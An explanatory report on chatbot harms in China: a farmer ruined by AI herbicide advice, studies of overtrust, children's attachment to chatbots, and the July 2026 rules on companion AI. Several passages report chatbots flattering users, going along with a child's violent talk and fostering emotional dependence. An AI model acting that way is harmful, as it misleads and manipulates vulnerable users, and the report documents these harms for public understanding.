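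One problem was the size of the sample. If 3 percent of the chatbot's answers were seriously wrong, he would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting 100 good answers in a row, so even a record that long can't rule out a 3 percent error rate. A 3 percent chance of losing a crop worth 150,000 yuan is an expected loss of 4,500 yuan, far more than the cost of a phone call to the advice line. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has published how many questions he asked.

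The other weakness was that most of his earlier questions probably left room for error. If a chatbot recommends fertilising a few days too early, the crop still grows and the farmer never learns that the advice was poor, but the wrong herbicide can kill the whole crop overnight. A year of acceptable answers about timing was therefore little evidence that the software would give good advice about herbicides.

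Experiments suggest that people have trouble spotting bad AI advice even when they haven't had a year of good advice from it first. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) showed 300 people answers to medical questions, some written by doctors on an online health platform and the rest by a language model. Physicians sorted the AI answers into high and low accuracy, but the participants didn't see those grades.

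The participants could not reliably tell the AI answers from the doctors'. They rated the inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and many said they would follow the advice even when it was potentially harmful. The study measured what people said they would do, though, and someone who has to swallow a pill or spray a field may be more careful. It also used GPT-3, which is several generations old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes may be harder to spot.

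Expertise gives only limited protection against bad AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult AI recommendations. For one group, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. That group scored 73 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent for the group without planted errors. This is more direct evidence of automation bias than the ratings in the Shekar study, because the planted errors changed what the doctors concluded. However, the trial was small, and the written cases carried no risk to patients.

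People don't always follow a chatbot's advice, even when they should. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. When given the full scenarios directly, the AI models identified a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 percent, no better than a control group using other sources of their choice. Some chatbot users left out important details when describing the symptoms, and some didn't adopt correct suggestions from the chatbot.

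So automation bias is only part of the problem. People who can't tell a chatbot's good answers from its bad ones can trust it too much on one question and too little on the next. None of these studies involved farmers or Chinese chatbots, but doctors with training in AI made the same kind of mistake, so Wu's age or schooling is unlikely to be the main explanation.

### How common is this kind of harm?

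Wu's case shows that a chatbot can produce a ruinous spraying plan and that an experienced user may follow it, but we can learn very little from it about how often this happens. If one in ten of the 14 million farm, forestry and fishery workers who use AI asks about a pesticide once a year, chatbots give 1.4 million answers about pesticides a year. If one answer in 10,000 ruined a field, 140 fields would be ruined each year. At one in a million, it would be one or two. A single well-publicised case is compatible with either rate, because nobody knows what fraction of ruined fields reach the news.

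Wu's case reached the news because he went to Lizhi and asked for help, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. He also had a saved conversation, a large field and damage that appeared overnight. A farmer who lost a tenth of a crop to a poor recommendation might blame the weather, and one who felt embarrassed might tell nobody, so the true number of such cases would be higher than the number reported. Counting articles would overstate the number, though, since the three that the database lists under Wu's case all describe the same field.

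A count of AI-related losses would leave out the most important comparison, which is between chatbots and the advice they replace. Farmers damaged crops with the wrong herbicide before chatbots existed, sometimes on the advice of a dealer with stock to sell. Chatbots could reduce the total damage, despite some spectacular failures, if they are wrong less often than the people farmers used to ask, but they could increase it if they mainly replace technicians who would have come to look at the field. County plant-protection stations in Anhui already examine herbicide damage, and they could begin to answer this question by asking each farmer where the spraying advice came from.

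## How attached are Chinese children to chatbots, and does it harm them?

Many Chinese children confide in chatbots, and in the best national survey about a fifth said they would rather chat with AI than with people. The evidence that this harms them is much weaker. State media have described only a handful of children, the survey measured attitudes only once, and nearly all the experiments on companionship and flattery used adults outside China.

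### The children in the news

The most detailed case involves violent content more than attachment. On 11 August 2026, People's Daily Online's Japanese edition carried a CCTV report, *子どもが「AIパートナー」に心を打ち明けるとき、安全の境界線はどこにあるのか*, about a mother surnamed Liu who had given her five-year-old access to an AI for company and early learning. The child loved cartoons and talked to the AI about them, and after a while began to use violent language. When Liu read the chat history, she found that the AI had gone along with whatever the child said and invented one bloody cartoon spin-off after another. It had also recommended short videos that only looked like children's cartoons.

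The chat history makes Liu's account stronger than most, though the child may have picked up some of the language elsewhere. But a better content filter could have stopped the bloody stories without making the child any less attached to the AI.

Hehe, the 10-year-old who wanted his father to chat like AI, seems only mildly attached to it. The People's Daily report doesn't mention any trouble with friends, sleep or school. His father later decided he was partly at fault, because he had thought he was talking with his son when he was mostly asking about marks and behaviour. Sun Hongyan, who studies young people at the China Youth and Children Research Center, gave the newspaper figures that fit his account. When researchers asked whether parent and child had communicated that day, 80 percent of parents said yes, but only 20 percent of children did.

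The most serious case is the 15-year-old girl with the AI "vital friend". She was already in therapy for emotional problems at Beijing Anding Hospital, a psychiatric hospital, when staff learned about the AI friend. *Heart meets bot* (2026), the version of the story in the English-language state magazine Beijing Review, says the friend became one "she couldn't live without", which sounds more like dependence than the wording of the Chinese article does. Neither article says that the AI caused her problems.

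Clinicians at Anding say they are seeing many more young patients who rely heavily on AI chat. One doctor told CCTV that such cases had grown explosively over the past year or two, but the reports give no numbers. The share of China's population using generative AI more than doubled during 2025, so a clinic would see more heavy users even if chatbots had no effect on anyone's health. The doctor also said that parents usually discover the dependence only after they bring a child in for emotional or social difficulties, so clinicians don't see the children who chat with an AI every night and are doing fine.

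Teachers have noticed less than doctors. In June, China Youth Daily's *当孩子“只想和AI聊天”，家校如何补位* (2026) quoted a class teacher in Tianjin who had first read about confiding in AI in a research report. She found it a little painful, because she spent seven or eight hours a day with her pupils and they still took their troubles to a machine. Qin Ling, who heads research at a Shanghai girls' school, had seen more first-hand. She visited over 20 small rural schools to find out how AI companion devices worked for "left-behind" children, whose parents have moved away for work. The head of one school in Qinghai province asked her whether the AI could be made to say something other than nice things.

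None of these reports names the chatbot that the attached children used. Some of the children probably used Doubao, since it is popular. The Doubao users mentioned in the reports include a 10-year-old in Hunan who uses it for schoolwork and a woman in Tianjin, described in The Straits Times' *China wrestling with AI limits as tech gets more human-like* (2026), who had built herself an "AI husband".

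### The 2025 survey

Almost every Chinese article on the subject relies on a survey of schoolchildren that Sun's team ran in the summer of 2025. The team used multi-stage random sampling to reach 8,563 primary and secondary pupils in urban and rural parts of Beijing, Guangdong, Jiangsu, Henan, Sichuan, Shaanxi and Liaoning (Sun, 2026, *中小学生使用人工智能的影响因素与核心能力*). This sample is much better than an online poll's, but seven provinces can't represent all of China, and the answers are more than a year old.

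Overall, 61.7 percent of pupils had used AI. Use was slightly more common among primary pupils (60.0 percent) than junior secondary pupils (56.1 percent). GeekPark, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *AI，正在替你“养”孩子* (2026) that the youngest group was also the most likely to chat with AI or tell it private thoughts. Sun told People's Daily that she had expected AI to spread quickly among pupils, but not that so many young ones would use it for emotional company.

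News reports often leave out whom the percentages describe. Zou, for example, wrote that 71 percent of "respondents" use AI for homework, but only 61.7 percent of respondents had used AI at all. The figures for different uses must therefore be shares of AI users. Multiplying them by 0.617 gives the shares of all pupils shown in the table.

| Answer | Share of AI users | Share of all pupils |
| --- | --- | --- |
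| Use AI to help with homework | 71.0% | 43.8% |
| Chat with AI or tell it private thoughts | 35.2% | 21.7% |
| Take worries to AI rather than to people around them | 46.4% | 28.6% |
| Want to chat with AI, not with real people | 21.5% (probably) | 13.3% |

The last row is uncertain because the sources differ on which group the 21.5 percent describes. People's Daily gives the 46.4 percent as a share of pupils who use AI, then in the same sentence gives the 21.5 percent as a share of "children". Beijing Review applies both figures to AI users, while Sun's article just says "students". About one pupil in eight said they preferred AI to people if the 21.5 percent is a share of AI users, or more than one in five if it is a share of all pupils.

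The wording also varies. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that more than 20 percent "only wanted to chat with AI" and not with real people, and People's Daily also has "only". Sun's article omits the word, giving the statement as "want to chat with AI, don't want to chat with real people". The difference is small, because in both versions the child doesn't want to chat with real people. Neither version specifies how often a child feels this way, which matters more, because a child who has given up on other people could agree with the statement, and so could one who had quarrelled with a friend that morning.

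The 46.4 percent figure also does not reliably show that almost half of young users confide in AI instead of people. The statement in Sun's article was "when something is troubling me, I only want to ask AI", and more AI users agreed with it than said they chatted with AI or confided in it at all. Some of these children were probably describing how they felt rather than what they did, and others may have counted looking up a problem as "asking" but not as chatting.

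A better way to measure dependence is to look at what happens when the chatbot is unavailable. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children and technology, did something close to this in a national survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17, summarised in *How Kids and Teen Actually Use AI* (Gallagher, 2026). Some 20 percent of the children who used AI, and 42 percent of those who used it daily, said they would find it hard to go without it. Even this question doesn't separate emotional dependence from needing help with maths homework, and we can't tell from the two surveys whether Chinese or American children are more attached.

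### Who prefers AI to people?

Sun's data are more useful for showing which children prefer AI. The figures below are percentage-point gaps between pupils at opposite ends of three scales.

| Comparison | Want to chat with AI, not people | Have AI write their homework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very high or very low psychological stress | +29.6 | +11.7 |
| Very heavy or very light study load | +22.2 | +7.1 |
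| Very bad or very good relationship with parents | +25.1 | +3.8 |

Unhappiness is much more strongly correlated with preferring AI's company than with cheating on homework. Sun treats stress, study load and family relations as causes, and says that a good relationship with parents protects children. That is plausible, but these are correlations from one survey, and spending every evening with a chatbot may also worsen a child's relationship with their parents.

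Among children whose parents firmly opposed their using AI, 36.6 percent said they wanted to rely on it rather than think for themselves, compared with 19.5 percent of those whose parents supported it and discussed it with them. Sun concludes that prohibition makes the risks higher and harder to see, but the difference may have other explanations. If these figures also cover only AI users, they leave out children who obeyed a ban, and those who used AI despite their parents' opposition are likely to be unusually keen on it. Some parents may have banned AI because their child was already using it too much.

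### Leaning on AI for homework

Using AI for homework is far more common than preferring its company, but most of this use is less alarming than one might think from the 71 percent figure. That figure includes uses such as searching for information and generating ideas, according to Zou (2026) in *Large number of Chinese students using AI tools, nationwide survey finds*. A smaller group, 16.8 percent, had AI write their homework outright, and 20.5 percent said they wanted to rely on AI instead of thinking. Beijing Daily's *中小学生作业离不开“AI搭子”？* (2026) reports that essays are the worst affected.

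Another survey from the summer of 2025, by the China National Academy of Educational Sciences, found much heavier use among more than 320,000 pupils. People's Daily reports that 85.6 percent had used AI to complete homework, about twice the 43.8 percent in Sun's data. The newspaper gives this figure alongside one for central and western China, so it may not be national. A question about ever having used AI also gets more yeses than one about usual habits. Adults underestimated pupils' use. Only 13.8 percent of teachers and 17.8 percent of parents thought it was common.

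Many rural secondary pupils trust AI without checking it, as Wu did before he lost his sesame. In a 2026 survey of 7,316 of them, about 71 percent knew that AI makes mistakes, but 51 percent accepted whatever it told them and only 14 percent looked for the source, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *首份县域学生AI素养实证发布报告* (2026). The charity that released the survey shares its name with Alibaba's chatbot, Qwen. It has an interest in promoting AI lessons, but little interest in making chatbot users look credulous. These pupils have evidently heard general warnings that AI can be wrong, but the warnings haven't changed what they do.

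The Hunan family shows how homework help can go well. Li Linyun used to fight with her 10-year-old daughter, Weixiao, about schoolwork, then had Doubao supervise it, according to The Star's *China’s parents are outsourcing the homework grind to AI*, a reprinted New York Times article. Doubao explains grammar and marks photographs of finished work, though it occasionally makes mistakes. Li said that her daughter's marks had improved, that she no longer paid hundreds of dollars a month for English tutoring, and that they got on better. Weixiao liked being able to ask for an explanation as many times as she needed. She disliked the feature that watches her posture through the phone's camera, so her mother rarely turns it on.

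Researchers have run experiments on minors' use of chatbots for homework. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who could use an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot while practising maths did 48 percent better on the practice problems than students without one. In an exam without the chatbot, they did 17 percent worse than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more and largely avoided the loss in the exam. Xinmin Weekly (2026) reports a similar reversal in a study at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Students with an AI study companion did better on early tests, but two to three weeks later they had fallen behind those without one.

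Homework help from AI does cause harm, but the harm depends on how the tool works. The American think tank Brookings (2026) was more pessimistic after a year-long study of AI and students worldwide. It judged that the harms outweigh the benefits on the present path, but that governments, schools and companies could still change this. Beijing's education authorities have already set limits by age, according to Guangming Daily's *青少年用AI，如何用对用好？* (2026).

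### AI toys

The youngest children in the survey were primary pupils, so it doesn't cover the three- to five-year-olds for whom companies make many AI toys. GeekPark describes a child of four or five hugging a plush toy that has stored the child's name and yesterday's conversation, and asks whether kindergarten was fun today. Sales of AI toys on the shopping site JD.com grew sixfold in the first half of 2025 compared with the previous six months. The industry ministry put the Chinese market at 29 billion yuan (about $4.3 billion) that year.

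GeekPark argues that companies sell these toys to parents as screen-free education but design them mainly for emotional companionship. A parent who wants an English tutor may therefore buy a toy designed to be a friend. Strong sales don't show that children have become attached to the toys, though. According to the same article, fewer than 21 percent of users were satisfied with their AI toys, and buyers returned nearly half the units sold of some models. A four-year-old is more likely to abandon a toy that misunderstands them and answers slowly than to treat it as a substitute for a parent.

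State media also cover toys more favourably than chatbots. China Daily's *AI unlocks new future in parenting behavior* (2026), from late October, opens with "magical things" happening when a preschooler swipes a card on a parenting robot. Some of the most favourable coverage is about preschoolers, the age group researchers have studied least.

### Adults and older people

It is not clear that children are more attached to chatbots than young adults are. In April 2026 Tencent Research Institute, part of the company that makes the chatbot Yuanbao, published a survey of Chinese people aged 18 to 40. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) reports that more than 70 percent of users had formed an emotional connection with AI companions, and that 56 percent turned to AI about things that were difficult to talk about, while 14.4 percent preferred to confide in a person.

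The first figure probably describes people who already use companions, most of whom would be expected to feel some attachment. Xinmin Weekly gives a much lower figure, apparently for a broader group. It reports that 13.5 percent of young people were more inclined to confide in AI, still more than the share who favoured parents and relatives. Most of the gap between 13.5 and 56 percent may come from whom the researchers asked and whether the question was about awkward subjects or about confiding in general.

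Adults give reasons similar to children's. Li Huan, a marketing consultant in Beijing, told Beijing Review that he talks to an AI voice assistant for about an hour after work each day. He deals with people all day, has no energy left for them in the evening, and finds that the AI never gets annoyed or judges him. An adult can choose this deliberately, and it is hard to call it dependence without knowing whom he used to talk to during that hour.

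There are stories about older people but no comparable survey. Li describes a teacher in her 50s in Hebei who used to call her son, an AI trainer in Beijing, whenever she needed help with lesson plans. The calls stopped, and when he eventually asked why, she told him she had learned to use Doubao herself. This made her more independent but removed a regular reason for them to talk. If people in their 80s who live alone stop calling their families for the same reason, the lost calls may matter more than anything the chatbot says.

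### How attachment forms

A child can become attached to a chatbot through ordinary learning, even without believing it is a person. A child who feels bad, opens the app and feels a little better is more likely to open it the next time. Four features of chatbots strengthen this loop.

A chatbot's most basic appeal is that it is always available. A friend may be asleep or busy, but a chatbot answers at 2 a.m., so relief follows distress within seconds almost every time. People's Daily describes it as a friend who is always free, can make sense of a jumbled story and will listen to the same one over and over.

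Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers and people tend to rate agreement highly. A child who complains about a teacher is likely to hear that the feeling is understandable. This may be comforting and even true, but a good friend would sometimes add that the teacher had a point. Sun says children form a sense of themselves from other people's reactions and need those reactions to be honest. In her survey, 29.0 percent of respondents said that an AI's assessment could change how they saw themselves.

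Remembered details make the chatbot harder to replace. If it has saved the name of a child's rabbit and which classmate was unkind last week, the child doesn't have to explain everything again, as they would with a new friend or a school counsellor. Being remembered also feels like being cared about, because people who remember such details usually do care.

Finally, a chatbot doesn't sulk, need cheering up or tell other pupils what a child has said. A child talking to one can therefore avoid practising skills that human friendship demands, such as apologising, taking turns and putting up with boredom. Sun describes a vicious circle in which weak social skills lead a child to AI and the time spent with AI weakens the skills further. This is plausible for a child who spends hours a day with a chatbot, but her survey didn't test it. The opposite could also happen if a shy child rehearses a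 difficult conversation with a chatbot and then finds it easier to have with a classmate.

### Does the attachment cause harm?

The most relevant study of Chinese adolescents suggests that mental health problems lead to dependence on AI more than the reverse. Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *AI Technology panic—is AI Dependence Bad for Mental Health?*, surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice. The share they classed as dependent on AI rose from 17 to 24 percent between the surveys. Adolescents with more mental health problems in the first survey were more likely to be dependent in the second, but dependence in the first did not predict mental health problems in the second. Using AI to escape troubles or for company helped explain the link, but using it for entertainment or practical tasks did not.

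This is still only a correlation, though following the same people makes it more informative than Sun's single survey. The data predate the recent boom in China, and chatbots at the time were less fluent and had poorer memories. Harm that takes years to develop would also not show up between two surveys. Still, the result is consistent with the case of the girl at Anding, who was in treatment for emotional problems before anyone mentioned AI, and with the large differences by stress level in Sun's data.

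Randomised trials can separate cause from effect, but the main ones have used adults. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but tended to make them less emotionally dependent. Voice seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence at first, but the advantage shrank among heavy users.

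Newspapers usually quote this trial's finding that people who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. That finding is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may have talked more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one was worse than not using one.

A larger set of trials comes closer to testing attachment itself. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with the user, and randomly assigned 3,532 people across their trials. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, but showed growing signs of attachment to them and became keener to seek AI companionship in future. A month of use brought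 no detectable benefit to their mental or social wellbeing. Wanting something more while enjoying it less is a pattern familiar from addiction, although the researchers didn't find that wellbeing got worse.

The harm from flattery is clearer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people, including one in which participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

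These experiments are the best evidence for part of Sun's vicious circle, because the experimenters controlled the flattery. A 12-year-old whose chatbot tells her after every quarrel that she was right may apologise less and lose friends, which would give her more reason to talk to the chatbot. But the experiments measured what adults intended to do shortly afterwards, and nobody followed their friendships over the next year. Children could be more easily swayed than adults, or better protected because they have to see their classmates the next day.

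Other experiments show that chatbots can help lonely people, at least briefly. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion made adults feel less lonely, by about as much as talking to another person and by more than watching YouTube videos. In a week-long study, people felt less lonely after talking to the companion, apparently mainly because they felt heard. These results are compatible with the longer trials, because a conversation can relieve loneliness each evening without making someone less lonely by the end of the month.

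Sun doesn't want to keep children away from AI. She told People's Daily that adults had worried about every new medium from television to the internet, and that society had eventually learned to live with each of them. Chinese regulators were less accepting of video games, and set strict time limits for minors as part of a long effort against youth addiction (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Whether chatbots deserve similar treatment depends heavily on what they replace. In the survey of rural secondary pupils, 24 percent said their parents weren't around. For these children, an hour with a chatbot may replace an hour of watching short videos or lying awake. The loss could be much greater for a child who would otherwise spend that hour with friends next door. Neither the surveys nor the trials have yet compared the two groups.

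## Do the July rules reach these problems?

The Measures apply when a child has a virtual partner, but not when a farmer asks a chatbot about herbicides. It is unclear whether they apply when a child confides in an ordinary chatbot, and the largest companies have acted as though they don't. The companies withdrew custom personas from Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao by the day the rules took effect, but left ordinary chat in place.

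### What the Measures cover

According to a full Japanese translation of the Measures by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), Article 2 covers services that companies offer to the public in China, that simulate a person's character, way of thinking and manner of communicating, and that provide sustained emotional interaction. Emotional interaction includes care, companionship and support through text, images, audio or video.

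The article excludes customer service, question answering, work assistance, education and scientific research, but only if the service doesn't involve sustained emotional interaction. Summaries often drop this condition. For example, Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reports that workplace assistants and knowledge-sharing tools are not affected. Under the actual wording, a homework helper that also consoles a child every night isn't excluded just because its maker markets it for homework.

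The Measures don't define "sustained", a word that the regulator added after the December 2025 draft. A week of nightly conversations might be enough, or it might take months. It is also unclear whether the "service" is a whole app, one feature or what a particular user does with it. Doubao mostly answers questions, but some people use it mainly for comfort. *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, an analysis on the American law and policy site Just Security, finds that the Measures leave much of this judgement to the companies.

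Some vagueness was hard to avoid. In a Legal Daily column, *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展*, Chen Zihan (2026) points out that a conversation can amount to emotional manipulation even if every message in it is lawful. A regulator therefore has to look at how the product works over time, and no single message can show whether a service is covered. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (Dong and Wang, 2026) proposes adding a list of examples to the general definition, which would at least settle the common cases.

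### Duties and penalties

These are the articles that matter most for overreliance. They apply only to services within the scope of Article 2.

| Article | Main requirements |
| --- | --- |
| 8 | Don't induce emotional dependence by catering to users excessively. Don't use emotional manipulation to lead them into unreasonable decisions. |
| 10 | Don't make addiction or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service. Be able to warn users about overdependence. |
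| 13 | Respond to extreme emotions with calming content. Intervene if a user's life is at risk or the user faces or has suffered a major property loss, and alert a guardian or emergency contact. |
| 14 | Don't offer minors virtual partners, relatives or other virtual intimate relationships. Get a guardian's consent for other human-like services to children under 14. Provide a minor mode. |
| 18 | Tell users they are dealing with AI, and remind them prominently if they show signs of dependence. Remind all users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. |
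| 22 and 23 | Assess the service's safety before launch, after major changes, and on reaching 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users. |
| 30 | Penalties range from a warning to an order to stop the service, with fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000). |

The ban on inducing dependence may apply only when a chatbot also damages users' real relationships. The Chinese text puts only a comma between the phrase about dependence and the phrase about relationships. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) translates the comma as "and", while Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) has "or". If "and" is right, a regulator must prove both harms, and damage to relationships would be hard to prove if the person was already lonely.

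English summaries also disagree about who the two-hour reminder is for. Article 18 applies it to everyone, in a separate sentence, but Sixth Tone and Latham & Watkins describe it as a measure for users who already show signs of dependence. In either case, the reminder is easy to avoid. Someone who chats for 90 minutes three times a day never triggers it, and the text doesn't specify how long a break must be to reset the two hours.

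The reminder for dependent users is that the replies come from AI, which most of them already know. The Straits Times reported that the woman in Tianjin who mourned her "AI husband" had talked to him for two years and wrote that he wasn't real but "a string of code". In *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (People's Daily Overseas Edition, 2026), Yao Rong, an education professor at East China Normal University, said that children may gradually stop caring whether they are talking to a machine, as long as it responds and meets their emotional needs. The reminder could still interrupt a long session, but it is unlikely to correct a false belief.

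The safety assessment lets regulators examine the product itself. Companies must report how long people use the service, how old users are, and how the company identifies and handles users in crisis. Provincial regulators review the reports every year, and app stores must check that a service has completed its assessment. However, emotional dependence isn't a separate item in the assessment, as Just Security notes, so a company could report average usage without counting the users who can't stop using the service.

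The fines are tiny for a company of ByteDance's size. Where no other law sets a penalty, a company that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If the violation harms someone's life or health, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan. The maximum is a third more than the reported value of Wu's sesame. An order to stop the service, or removal from app stores, would cost a large company far more.

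### The farmer's question

The Measures came too late for Wu, and they wouldn't cover the same question today, because a request for a spraying plan is ordinary question answering or work assistance. They also wouldn't cover a request to identify a wild mushroom.

Wu came to ask the chatbot about everything, so a regulator could conceivably decide that he had an emotional relationship with it. Even then, the Measures would give him little protection, because no article requires a chatbot's answers to be correct. The ban on leading users into unreasonable decisions covers emotional manipulation and similar methods, whereas the chatbot made a mistake about a herbicide.

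The duty to intervene over a major property loss comes closest to covering these problems. When Wu told the chatbot that his sesame was dying, the company would arguably have had to offer help and alert his emergency contact, but by then the crop was beyond saving. To intervene before he sprayed, the system would have had to detect that its own plan was dangerous, and then it could have given him a better one. The duty makes more sense for someone who mentions that they are about to send their savings to a stranger, because the danger is visible in the conversation.

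### A child chatting with plain Doubao

If a 10-year-old like Hehe talks to Doubao every evening about school and friends, without choosing a persona, the Measures arguably apply because the child regularly gets companionship and support, which Article 2 lists as emotional interaction. The exclusion for education and question answering would not help ByteDance, because it covers only services without sustained emotional interaction.

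The argument against applying the rules to Doubao is that Article 2 describes what a company provides, and ByteDance provides a general assistant, even though the child has turned it into a confidant. Doubao may also not simulate a person's character closely enough to be covered, though any chatbot that speaks warmly in the first person does so to some degree. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, told Science and Technology Daily that the rules cover companions and role-playing characters but not task-based tools, and that the distinction between the two needs to be clearer.

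The text supports the broader reading somewhat better, because otherwise the condition attached to the exclusions would have little purpose. But that reading would be hard to apply. ByteDance would need a parent's consent for every Doubao user under 14 whose chats become emotional, and would have to identify those children among more than 400 million monthly users. It could instead require consent for all children under 14, but then they would need a parent's permission even to ask for help with fractions. Under a narrower reading, ByteDance would avoid this work, but children using Doubao would have none of the protections in the Measures.

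State media have blurred the distinction by citing children who chat with AI as a reason for the rules. People's Daily Overseas Edition describes a boy who started using AI before school age and often chatted late into the night. His mother said he lost interest in playing outside, became irritable and confided in his family less. When another parent warned him that he was standing at the edge of some steps, he got angry at the interference. The article says the boy was fascinated by the chat function but doesn't mention a persona. If he was using an ordinary assistant, the rules as the companies interpret them wouldn't protect him.

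People can also get a companion without a persona feature. Hong Shen, who studies AI users at Carnegie Mellon University, told The New York Times that people may be discovering they can make general-purpose tools such as DeepSeek more personal (*Women are falling in love with AI. It's a problem for Beijing*, 2026). A user can ask an ordinary chatbot to talk like an older brother, and the app's menu wouldn't show that it was being used as a companion.

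### A child with a custom persona

A custom persona fits Article 2 much better. It has a name, a character and a way of speaking, and on Doubao each had its own memory of past conversations, according to IT之家's *豆包智能体将于7月15日下线，官方建议提前完成备份* (2026). If the persona is a partner or relative, Article 14 bans companies from offering it to anyone under 18, even with a parent's consent.

Virtual friends are harder to classify. The article bans "virtual relatives, virtual partners and other virtual intimate relationships", and it is unclear whether a close friend counts. If friends aren't covered, a 13-year-old would need a guardian's consent for one, but a 15-year-old wouldn't. It is also unclear whether the persona's description or the child's feelings determine the type of relationship. The Information interviewed An Xu (a pseudonym), a 15-year-old in Shanghai who saw her Doubao companion "as family,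 even as a lover". The companion appeared on her phone as a picture of a boy. A company that checked only for the word "boyfriend" could miss a case like hers.

The ban also depends on knowing who is a minor. Companies must take "effective measures" to identify children, but the rules don't specify a method. A People's Daily commentary, *严禁向未成年人提供虚拟亲密关系服务* (2026), said that minor modes had often been a formality that teenagers could easily get around. China's national ID system makes strict checks possible, though a child can still register with a parent's number.

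Maoxiang, ByteDance's separate companion app, shows how much can depend on the age check. Just Security found that Maoxiang's privacy policy, updated on 15 July, said only that the app "may" verify age. Minor mode came on if users said they were underage, and was otherwise optional. In that mode, the companions were gone and only four personas remained: a physics teacher, a homework helper, an English teacher and a classical Chinese tutor. A child who claimed to be an adult might therefore keep access to all the companions.

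### The withdrawal of custom personas

Tencent acted first, removing the companion feature from Yuanbao on 30 June. Doubao announced on the evening of 3 July that its agents would go offline on 15 July. Qwen followed the next day, with an earlier closing date for the personas most likely to fall under the rules. It would close human-like and user-made agents on 10 July and the rest on 15 July, according to 羊城晚报's *豆包、千问：7月15日，智能体功能将下线* (2026). People who had built a companion on Qwen therefore had six days' notice, compared with 12 on Doubao.

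Doubao attributed the change to "product function adjustments", but Chinese state media confirmed that the shutdowns were meant to comply with the rules, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026). Sang linked the removals to the agents' long-term memory and assigned roles, which can make users feel they are talking to a real person.

The companies removed more than the Measures required. The rules still allow adults to have virtual partners if the company meets its other duties. *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that the companies also withdrew personas for language practice and writing. Many of these would have qualified for the exclusions. Huang Wenhong, a researcher at a state industry institute, told Science and Technology Daily that the rules put guardrails on custom agents rather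 than brakes.

The cost of compliance probably explains much of the difference. Users could create agents freely, so the companies would have had to separate tutoring agents from romantic ones and keep checking as conversations changed. If even one in 3,000 of Doubao's monthly users talked to a persona, the feature would have passed the 100,000-user threshold for a safety assessment. Moving personas to Maoxiang let ByteDance keep these duties away from its main app. The companies also had reason to be wary of sexual content. Sixth Tone reports that it led the developer MiniMax to withdraw an earlier companion app, Glow, from several app stores in 2023.

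ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent shut down companion features inside general-purpose apps, and Maoxiang stayed open. *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026) instead reports that the rule forced the three companies to pull their companion apps. The number of "boyfriends" lost is also unknown. Doubao had more than 8 million agents in May 2024, but some users had made several and many agents weren't romantic. ByteDance has not published a newer count, according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners*, although Doubao's monthly users grew almost fifteenfold over the next two years.

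### How users reacted

Some users described the loss as a bereavement or a breakup. A 24-year-old postgraduate in Kunming told Sixth Tone that she had talked for more than five hours a day to an agent based on Scaramouche, a video game character. She credited it with pulling her out of a spiral of self-doubt. On their last day, they talked about their shared memories of watching fireworks and cooking. Afterwards she used text-to-speech software to preserve the character's voice and tried to recreate the character on other platforms, but none of the copies seemed right.

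Another woman had modelled an agent on her ex-boyfriend, using recordings of his voice, and exchanged over 35,000 messages with it. She is the kind of user the rules were meant to protect. She said the chatting had become an addiction and made her cling to the past, and she had begun to value the agent more than her memories of the real man. Yet she also grieved when it disappeared. She joined a group campaigning for users' rights, paid for a replacement on another platform, and said she would gladly pay Doubao to bring the feature back.

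There is much less reporting on minors. An Xu, who had relied on her companion to cope with loneliness, expected to feel "much worse" without it, but her account doesn't show how she coped. A user in Hebei with few friends at school, whose age Sixth Tone doesn't give, said the agent had acted as her psychologist late at night and that life had become boring since she lost it. Just Security found that some parents of small children were relieved.

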